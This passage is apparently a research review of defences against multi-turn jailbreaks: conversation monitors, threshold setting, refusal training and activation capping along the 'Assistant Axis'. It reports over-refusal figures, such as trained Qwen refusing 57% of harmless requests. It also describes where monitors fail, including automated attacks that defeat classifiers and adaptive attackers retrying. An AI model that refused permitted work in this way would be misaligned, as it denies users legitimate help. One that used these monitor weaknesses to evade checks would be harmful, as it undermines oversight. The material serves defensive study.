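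When the total is high but still below the limit, SafeDream simulates several continuations of the conversation, some with an attacker and some with an ordinary user. A large gap between the two sets of outcomes triggers an early alarm. On about 30,000 attack conversations and harmless ones on the same topics, SafeDream detected 88.7% of the attacks, on average 1.1 turns before the model would have complied. It raised false alarms in 7.9% of the harmless conversations.

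Removing the running total raised detection from 88.7% to 93.8%, but it also raised false alarms from 7.9% to 13.8%. The running total therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms, though the system missed a few more attacks with it. An alarm from the full system multiplies the odds that a conversation is an attack by about 11 (0.887/0.079), compared with about 7 without the running total. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 900 would be correct even with the full system. The harmless test conversations were unusually hard because they covered the same subjects as the attacks, so the monitor might raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use.

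GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations, and Yan and colleagues replaced any that their safety classifiers flagged. So the monitor may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style, or the removal of borderline cases may have made its task easier. Detection got much worse when the researchers shuffled the turns. The chance that a random attack scored higher than a random harmless conversation fell from 91% to 63%. This suggests that the monitor uses the order of turns, though shuffled conversations are also unlike its training data.

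SafeDream adds less than 5 milliseconds per turn, plus up to 100 more when it runs a simulation. However, Yan and colleagues tested it with only one target model, and they warn that it may need retraining for new families of attack. The attacks came from existing collections, so no attacker could adapt to the monitor.

A running total helps most when each turn is only slightly suspicious. *HRGuard* (2026), which describes a safeguard against relationship manipulation in multi-turn conversations, reports almost identical results from scoring single turns, scoring the accumulated conversation, and doing both. The attackers' individual messages already scored well above the limit, so accumulation added little.

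*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis showing that a monitor needs more than the average risk per turn. Six turns with a risk of 0.3 have the same average as one such turn, although six independent warnings are much stronger evidence. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes tracking several quantities at once: how far the topic has drifted, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed and whether its refusals are softening.

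### Finding the turn that completes the harm

A monitor may correctly suspect a user and still interrupt too early, before the model has given away anything useful. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, trained a monitor called TurnGate to find the first turn at which the conversation would contain enough information to carry out the harmful aim:

t* = min { t : the conversation, including the reply at turn t, is sufficient for the harm }

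The same series of questions may be harmless if the model answers in general terms and dangerous if it supplies the missing details. TurnGate therefore examines the model's proposed reply as well as the conversation history before deciding whether to release the reply.

The researchers generated 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on most of these and compared it with other monitors on the rest:

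| Monitor | Attacks missed (%) | Attacks stopped too early (%) | Harmless dialogues allowed (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2, history and proposed reply | 78.7 | 7.3 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 41.2 | 29.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with one label per dialogue | 8.9 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| TurnGate | 17.7 | 40.9 | 83.4 |

Llama Guard let almost everything through even with the full dialogue. GPT-5.2 also missed most attacks, so access to the history is not enough by itself. TurnGate allowed about as many harmless dialogues as GPT-5.2 with the same information but missed far fewer attacks, which seems to be because it was trained on the exact turn. Wei and colleagues found that TurnGate does nearly as well when each training reward reflects only the current turn, so it may be recognising when a reply would be sufficient for an attack rather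 than looking ahead.

TurnGate still stopped one in six harmless dialogues. These dialogues were written with the same technical vocabulary as the attacks, so the rate for ordinary users should be much lower, but chemists and security researchers have conversations much like them. The test set covers only about 60 harmful requests, with 20 dialogues for each, so the figures are less precise than the number of dialogues suggests. TurnGate missed 50% of cybersecurity attacks when Shen and colleagues trained it on chemistry, and 41% of chemistry attacks when they trained it on cybersecurity.

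The team also tested attackers who could see which replies got through and adapt. These attackers succeeded on 26% of requests with one round of up to five attempts, and on just under 68% with five rounds. Five independent rounds at 26% would succeed on 1 − 0.74⁵, or about 78%, so the extra tries alone could explain the increase. TurnGate did better than the other monitors in this test, but a service that allowed unlimited attempts would lose much of the protection.

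Shen and colleagues say that a monitor this small adds negligible delay. But it checks the complete reply before releasing it, so users would have to wait for the whole answer instead of watching it appear word by word.

### Setting the threshold

Every monitor needs a limit at which it acts. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) sets that limit with a statistical method called conformal prediction. A developer collects n example attacks and chooses the share γ of future attacks to stop before the model shows any harmful reply. The method then finds the most permissive limit that would have stopped at least γ(n + 1) of the examples in time. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the limit must stop at least 90 of them.

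The monitor will then have at least a 90% chance of stopping the next attack, if that attack comes from the same mix as the examples. The guarantee holds for any scoring method, even a useless one, because a monitor can always meet the target by blocking everyone. Keeping false alarms low still requires a good scoring method.

With the limit set so that it stopped 5% of harmless conversations, Conf-Guard let through 3.4% to 12.5% of attacks written by AI models and 47.2% of those written by people, the latter with a margin of error of about ten points. In both tests, the researchers had instructed the target model to put compliance ahead of safety. When the model had only its normal safety training, 19.8% of the human-written attacks succeeded. Conf-Guard's worse results on human-written attacks are a reason not to rely on tests with AI-written attacks alone.

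The experiment also shows that extra context can make a classifier worse. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem tested a small version of Llama Guard with and without the conversation history, again at a 5% false-alarm rate. On the four sets of AI-written attacks, 22% to 48% succeeded without the history and 43% to 73% with it. On the human-written attacks, the history made little difference.

Most of Conf-Guard's scores depend only on the current turn. It stops the conversation at the first turn that crosses the limit and does not add up weaker warnings. As a result, the longer a harmless conversation runs, the more likely Conf-Guard is to stop it by mistake. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, Conf-Guard would stop 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations.

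The guarantee becomes less reliable when attackers change their methods. When the researchers set the limit using some attack strategies and tested it on others, the guaranteed rate held in most cases but not all. An attacker trying to defeat the monitor has good reason to look for the exceptions.

A numerical score also gives a wrongly blocked user little to appeal against. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, replace the single score with ten written rules about 15 kinds of fact, such as whether the user has stated a harmful aim or the model has supplied procedural detail. They write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. For instance,

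F(p ∧ X q)

means that p is true at some turn and q is true at the next one. Four of the rules concern a single turn and six concern neighbouring turns. A harmful request can't trigger any of them unless the model has also given substantive help.

Each alarm lists the rule and the turns that triggered it, so a reviewer can check it. But software still has to decide whether an ordinary sentence states a harmful aim, and a mistake in that decision will produce a wrong verdict however precise the rules are.

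### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has tried on real traffic. The system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is named after a written "constitution" about these subjects, which the company uses to generate training examples.

The previous version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Testers defeated it, in part because the output classifier didn't receive the input. Its replacement, an "exchange classifier", judges the reply together with the conversation before it. It runs while the model is writing, so it can interrupt an answer.

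Running a separate language model on every exchange is expensive, so the final system has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates risk from the internal activity the protected model has already produced:

risk at token t = σ(w · h_t + b)

Here h_t is the activity at that token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability. The system averages the probe's raw scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word can't trigger an alarm on its own. This is the same principle as pooling turns, applied within a single reply.

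If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if a single method obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's would be.

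| System | Computing cost (previous version = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million test queries | Real queries flagged (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous version | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Two language-model classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

The final system uses far less compute than the previous version, but the improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous version. If the two systems were equally secure, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about 15% of the time. The two sets of tests also used different protected models and, in the later rounds, different questions and rewards.

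Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the share of queries flagged fell to 0.05%, from 0.38% in the original 2025 paper on these classifiers. In their own comparison the drop was smaller, from 0.073% to 0.05%, and the two intermediate versions flagged slightly fewer queries than the final one. Even at these low rates, most flagged queries could be harmless. If one query in 10,000 were a real attack and the final system caught every one, four out of five of its flags would be false alarms.

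Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions. But *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports an automated attack that defeated Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the same attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the latest deployed classifier on three Claude models. Months of human testing are therefore not enough to show that a classifier will withstand an automated search.

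### Removing the context instead of adding it

Kumarappan and Mujoo propose the opposite approach in *Evaluating and Mitigating Contextual Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025). Their defence, "pretext stripping", has the safety system judge the final request again without the conversation before it. This is meant to prevent a false story about why the user needs the information from influencing the judgement.

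In their own experiments, removing the conversation history made GPT-4o mini refuse or fail to answer almost all requests about illegal activities, but made GPT-4o more likely to produce offensive content. Judging every request only by its last message would therefore have reduced the harm from GPT-4o mini but increased it from GPT-4o.

The system could avoid this problem by using the stripped request as a second check and refusing if either check led to a refusal. An attack could then succeed no more often than the lower of the two rates. On the reported figures, that limit would be 0.7% for GPT-4o mini and 27.4% for GPT-4o on illegal activities. For GPT-4o on offensive content, it would be 66.0%, so the second check might achieve nothing.

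These estimates come from the attack results, not from a test of the defence. Kumarappan and Mujoo's figures also do not measure how often it would refuse harmless requests. Someone who has spent ten turns discussing how to store medicine safely around children might ask what dose is dangerous, and that question looks more suspicious without the earlier conversation. The extra check should take little compute, since it covers only one message. Pretext stripping is meant for requests that are plainly harmful once the story around them is removed. It can do little when the last message makes sense only in light of the earlier ones, as in Crescendo, and an exchange classifier is better suited to those attacks.

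### Linking conversations, and the cost to privacy

Automated attacks often need many attempts, so a company that examines its traffic in batches can spot them more easily. The attack on Constitutional Classifiers used accounts that were exempt from bans. The researchers note that an ordinary account would probably have been banned after repeated warnings, and they recommend using batch monitoring alongside classifiers that judge one interaction at a time.

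The simplest version counts warnings by account. But if 0.05% of harmless queries triggered a warning, someone who sent 20 queries a day would get three or four warnings a year, and a biologist would probably get more. A business that sent a million queries a day on behalf of its customers would get about 500 warnings a day, even if no customer was an attacker. A fair rule would have to consider how many queries an account sends, how close together the warnings are and whether several people share the account.

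Other systems look for related requests without relying on accounts. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a monitor that converts each request into a list of numbers representing its apparent purpose, then compares that list with those of earlier requests. The monitor is trained to give similar numbers to fragments of the same harmful project, even when their topics differ. Harmless requests can still land near a harmful group because they share its subject, so the system reuses its earlier verdict when a new request nearly duplicates an old one. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) concludes that grouping similar requests will not stop attackers who refine their queries through repeated attempts.

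All of these cross-session methods require the company to keep text, warnings or numerical summaries after a conversation ends, whereas a session-level monitor could delete its score along with the transcript. Numerical summaries are harder to read than text, but they are not necessarily anonymous or harmless. TwinGate's summaries are meant to preserve the purpose of a request, which the user may want to keep private.

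Linking conversations also changes what a user's words can be used for. Someone might ask about fatal drug interactions while caring for a sick parent, then ask about locks months later after losing a key. Neither conversation is very concerning alone, but a system that combined them could treat the person as a suspect. The user could not know which old question had counted against them.

A company could reduce the intrusion by keeping only flagged exchanges, letting old warnings expire and using weak evidence to trigger another automated check instead of a ban. Human review before a ban would protect some innocent users from losing their accounts, but it would also intrude on users' privacy. In the example with six suspicious turns, reviewers would read the conversations of about 14 innocent people for every attacker they found.

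## Defences that keep the model's behaviour steady

Developers can make the model itself harder to persuade, whereas a monitor can interrupt a conversation but leaves the model as persuadable as before. They can train the model on multi-turn attacks so that it still refuses harmful requests late in a conversation, or adjust its internal activity as it writes so that it stays close to its default persona. Both methods have greatly reduced harmful replies in tests, but they may also make the model refuse harmless requests or ignore a user who is right.

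### Training on multi-turn attacks

Researchers usually make training data by running known attacks on a model and replacing the harmful replies with safe ones. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 conversations from five automated attacks, including Crescendo and X-Teaming. They added 2,400 everyday conversations and 600 harmless ones about sensitive subjects. Without those 600, a model could learn to refuse whenever a topic sounded dangerous.

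The trained model writes a short assessment before each reply. In it, the model lists any signs of manipulation, such as a claim of authority or gradual escalation, and rates the plausibility of both a harmless and a harmful reading of the conversation. It then scores the conversation's risk from 1 to 5 and decides whether to answer fully, answer within limits or decline.

The model is first trained to imitate assessments written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, then trained further with reinforcement learning. Half of the reward depends on whether the reply suits the situation, 30% on the risk score and 20% on the list of signs. A risk score that is one point too low is penalised twice as heavily as one that is one point too high. Refusing a harmless request is also penalised, so the model can't get a high reward by refusing everything.

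Training cut the average success rate of seven attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 74.9% to 14.5%. The training conversations came from five of these attacks, whose average fell from 79.0% to 12.5% on new requests. Most of the protection carried over to the two attacks not used in training, FITD and AMA, whose average fell from 64.6% to 19.6%.

STAIR, an earlier defence that trains a model to reason about the safety of single requests, did almost as well as TRACE on the two unfamiliar attacks, allowing only six more successes across 240 tests. The bigger difference was that STAIR refused far more harmless requests. It fully answered just 44% and 62% of those in two test sets, whereas TRACE answered 93% and 94%, about the same as the original model.

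A single-message attack still succeeded on 11.7% of requests within three tries and 38.3% within ten. Miah and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows the format of the assessment might manipulate it.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, use a simpler reward. Their model also assesses the user's intent, then writes an explicit decision to comply or refuse before it replies. The researchers know whether each training conversation began from a harmful or a harmless request, so a simple rule can check the decision:

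reward = 1 if the decision is correct and a reply follows it, otherwise 0

The second condition stops the model from earning the reward by deciding to refuse and then writing nothing. Only the last turn counts, because that is where these attacks make their real request. In another version, a judge model scores the reply, and the model may also redirect the user to something safe. The average in the table covers five sets of attacks, and the last two columns show how often the model refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones:

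| Model | Safe replies, average (%) | Safe replies to human-written attacks (%) | Refused on XSTest (%) | Refused on XSB (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rule | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judge | 92.9 | 71.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, rule | 93.4 | 75.2 | 26.4 | 56.8 |
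| Qwen3-8B, judge | 87.6 | 63.1 | 16.8 | 42.6 |

The training data contained no human-written attacks, and 25% to 42% of such attacks still succeeded after training. Conf-Guard had the same weakness. The test also replayed fixed messages, so the attackers couldn't adapt to the new defence.

Ma and colleagues trained several older defences on the same data. The best of these on Llama was X-Boundary, a 2025 method that separates harmful from harmless patterns in the model's internal activity. With X-Boundary, 86.3% of Llama's replies were safe, but only 64.6% of Qwen's were. MUSE-D, another 2025 method, learns from pairs of safe and unsafe replies. It did better on Qwen (85.7%) than on Llama (67.2%). A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

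Qwen went from refusing 16% of the harmless requests in one test to refusing 57%, so Ma and colleagues seem too generous in calling the loss of helpfulness modest. TRACE avoided this problem on XSTest, the one set of harmless requests that both teams used. The likely reason is its 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. Ma and colleagues matched their harmless conversations to the attacks in form and length, but took them from a general chat collection.

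Most of the protection in *ShallowDefend* seems to come from the explicit decision. When the researchers removed it but kept the assessment of intent, the model resisted human-written attacks less well than it had before any training.

Training on conversations may not be essential. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the other method of that name, trains only on single harmful requests, each paired with a safe and an unsafe reply, and concentrates on the words that matter most for refusing. Across five models and seven multi-turn attacks, the average attack success rate was 29.0%, compared with 52.8% for earlier methods. Scores on two tests of knowledge and common sense fell by at most 1.23 points, but those tests don't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests.

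Li, Li and colleagues also work out when such training should carry over to a conversation. Suppose it makes a harmful continuation ten times less likely after a single request. If moving that request into a long conversation changes the probability by at most a factor of two, for both the original model and the trained one, then the training still makes the continuation at least 10/(2 × 2) = 2.5 times less likely. If the conversation can change the probability by a factor of four, no reduction is guaranteed. The guarantee also applies only where the conversation has the same harmful aim as a request in the training data.

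### Finding the Assistant Axis

Training changes what a model tends to do, but it doesn't show whether the model is drifting from its usual character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure of this drift inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They told each model to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and asked every character the same 240 questions under five different instructions. A judge model picked out the replies in which the model had fully adopted the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the network's internal activity over the words of those replies. They did the same for replies in which the model behaved as usual. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

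v = (average activity as the default Assistant) − (average activity across adopted roles)

Each average is a long list of numbers, so v is a direction in the space of possible activity. A reply's position along v shows how closely the model's activity resembles that of the default Assistant. The researchers also searched for the main difference between the roles, without specifying which end was the Assistant, and found a similar direction in all three models. Characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators and consultants were at the other.

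Lu and colleagues then tested whether the direction affects behaviour. Pushing the activity away from the Assistant made models more likely to claim a human name or a life history. Pushing it towards the Assistant reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks that cast the model as a villain. The model usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

### Which conversations move the model

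To find out what causes drift, the researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. Requests for help with code and most requests for help with writing kept the models near the Assistant end. Conversations about emotional problems and philosophical discussions about whether AI is conscious moved them away from it. None of the simulated users was attempting a jailbreak.

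The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the effect of pressure on a model builds up gradually, although the user's latest message also depends on the earlier conversation.

Drift can also reverse. In one conversation, Qwen received a jailbreak prompt to play a broker of illegal financial information and moved far from the Assistant. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to the normal range and refused the next harmful question in half of the runs.

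Fifteen turns may be too few to show every kind of drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that the persona drifted in coding sessions lasting thousands of steps.

A model's distance from the Assistant persona only roughly predicts whether it will give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. Qwen's position relative to the Assistant after the first turn accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in how often it gave a harmful answer. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

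### How activation capping works

Activation capping limits how far the model can move from the Assistant. If h is the network's activity at one point in the text and τ is the limit, the method replaces h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Despite its name, the cap sets a lower limit, τ, on ⟨h, v⟩, the position of h along the axis. If the position is below τ, the formula raises it to τ and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. Otherwise, the minimum in the formula is zero and nothing changes.

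Vectors of two numbers are enough to show the calculation, though a real model's vectors have thousands. Let v be (0.6, 0.8), τ be 3 and h be (1, 2). The position of h is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, which is 0.8 below τ. Adding 0.8 × v to h gives (1.48, 2.64), whose position is 3. This works because v has a length of 1, and with a longer v the correction would overshoot.

Lu and colleagues applied the cap at neighbouring layers (successive stages of the network's processing), using 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama. The best limit was close to the average position of a normal Assistant reply, so the cap also affects cases that aren't extreme.

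With these settings, harmful replies to 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts fell by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. A large risk remains, because a jailbreak that worked 80% of the time would still work 32% of the time after a 60% reduction. The researchers seem to have chosen the settings using the same tests, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

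The evidence from long conversations consists of a few examples. In one, Qwen encouraged a user's delusions about having awakened an AI, and in another, Llama encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen became more cautious about the user's theory and Llama recognised signs of serious distress. These examples show that capping can help outside jailbreaks, but not how often it does.

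A cap set in English may not suit other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found a separate axis for Qwen in each of 31 languages. In all 30 languages other than English, the model's normal state was below the English limit, so the cap would alter even ordinary replies. Pushing activity towards the Assistant still has some promise in these languages. Across nine languages, it lowered the rate of harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9% when a jailbreak assigned the model a harmful character.

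### Internal activity and claims based on text

Liu and Lin concluded from a model's answers that HPM had changed the model's "operational morality". Lu and colleagues have stronger evidence for their claim, because they changed the models' internal activity directly and saw the replies change. Their experiments show that the axis affects harmful behaviour in these models.

These results do not show that every harmful reply comes from drift, or that a drifting model doubts itself. The name "Assistant Axis" is an interpretation. The researchers chose it after seeing which characters were at each end, and a judge model had sorted the replies by reading their text. The full set of persona directions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activity during ordinary chats. All three models are fairly small by the standards of late 2026, and none used step-by-step reasoning.

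The axis may not measure a continuous state either. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes an experiment that capped Qwen's activity only while it wrote its replies. The replies stayed near the Assistant end, but Qwen's activity while reading the user's messages was much the same as without the cap. This suggests that the persona is active mainly while the model is writing, but the evidence comes from only one conversation.

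Text is still useful for studying closed models, whose internal activity outsiders can't measure. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed the writing style of three models over 100 turns. Models told to be sarcastic became less hostile and those told to be cold became warmer, so both moved back towards their default style. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that an emotional topic can pull the default Assistant out of character, because the models here started from an assigned style.

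### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic also uses Claude's constitution in training to make the model's character stable. The version on Anthropic's website says that Claude should have a "settled, secure sense of its own identity". If users try to unsettle it with philosophical challenges or manipulation, it should respond from security rather than anxiety. It can admit that it is unsure whether it is conscious and still be clear about its values. The constitution also says that Claude doesn't have to go along with attempts to change its basic character through role-play or persistent pressure.

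Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to stay open to other viewpoints and take responsibility for its mistakes, so stability is not supposed to mean refusing to reconsider. It also distinguishes between discussing an argument and acting on it. It warns that a series of plausible steps can lead to a harmful conclusion, and that deception can be "difficult to detect from within a single conversation". That passage is about Claude taking drastic action on its own initiative, but the same caution would make sense when a user argues that a safety rule shouldn't apply.

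In its announcement, Anthropic says that the constitution "directly shapes Claude's behavior", though Claude may not always live up to it. A third-party guide also called *Claude's Constitution* reports that Claude models consistently endorsed its emphasis on honesty when asked about the text. Neither the company's description nor the models' approval measures how Claude behaves under pressure, and the personality studies found that a model's description of itself can be a poor guide to what it does.

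Mindgard's conversation doesn't settle the question either, because its target was probably Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out before Anthropic published this constitution. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training included the passages on stability, then put both under the same pressure. Outsiders can't run that test on Claude because they can't retrain it.

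### Testing firmness and openness together

Any of these defences could make a model resist legitimate requests. Miah and colleagues include fictional framing among their signs of manipulation, but novelists have good reason to use it. A user may also keep pressing after a refusal because the refusal was a mistake. Activation capping pulls the model away from role-play by design. Qwen still accepted roles with the cap on, but none of the four ability tests measured how well it played a harmless character.

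A test that uses only false statements can't show whether a model also rejects true ones. Every statement in the Arizona experiment was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* is better because it tests valid corrections as well as misleading ones.

Such a test could start with a factual question and an answer already in the transcript. The answer would be right in half of the conversations and wrong in the other half, and the user would object to it in the same tone each time. Supplying the answers would avoid a bias. If researchers waited for the model to make its own mistakes, the correct objections would mostly concern questions it found hard. Let a be the share of correct objections that the model accepts and b the share of mistaken ones:

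score = a − b

The score is the percentage of correct objections a model accepts minus the percentage of mistaken ones it accepts. A model that accepts 90% of correct objections and 20% of mistaken ones scores 70 points, while a model that never changes its answer or always gives in scores zero. Researchers should report both percentages as well as the score, because 90% and 40% give the same score as 60% and 10%, but the first model is much easier to mislead. A defence that lowers both percentages by 20 points makes the model less likely to change its answer but no better at telling correct objections from mistaken ones.

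The same design works for refusals. Each transcript would begin with the model refusing a request, harmless in half of the conversations and harmful in the other half. The user would then say the refusal was a mistake. Here, a is the share of harmless requests that the model then answers, and b is the share of harmful ones. For role-play, a would be the share of harmless roles that the model keeps up throughout the conversation, and b the share of harmful requests it fulfils while in character.

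Scoring each turn would show when the model gives way and whether it recovers. *CoMPASS* (2026) scores how far a chatbot resists or goes along at each turn, but under a different kind of pressure, in which a model posing as a user tries to form an emotional bond with the chatbot. It covers eight leading models in 800 conversations of up to 12 turns.

To evaluate a defence, researchers would run the same conversations with and without it, giving each version the same number of tries. The judge shouldn't know which version wrote a reply. With 200 correct and 200 mistaken objections, a score of 70 points would have a margin of error of about seven points, so the test could detect a large loss of openness but not a small one.
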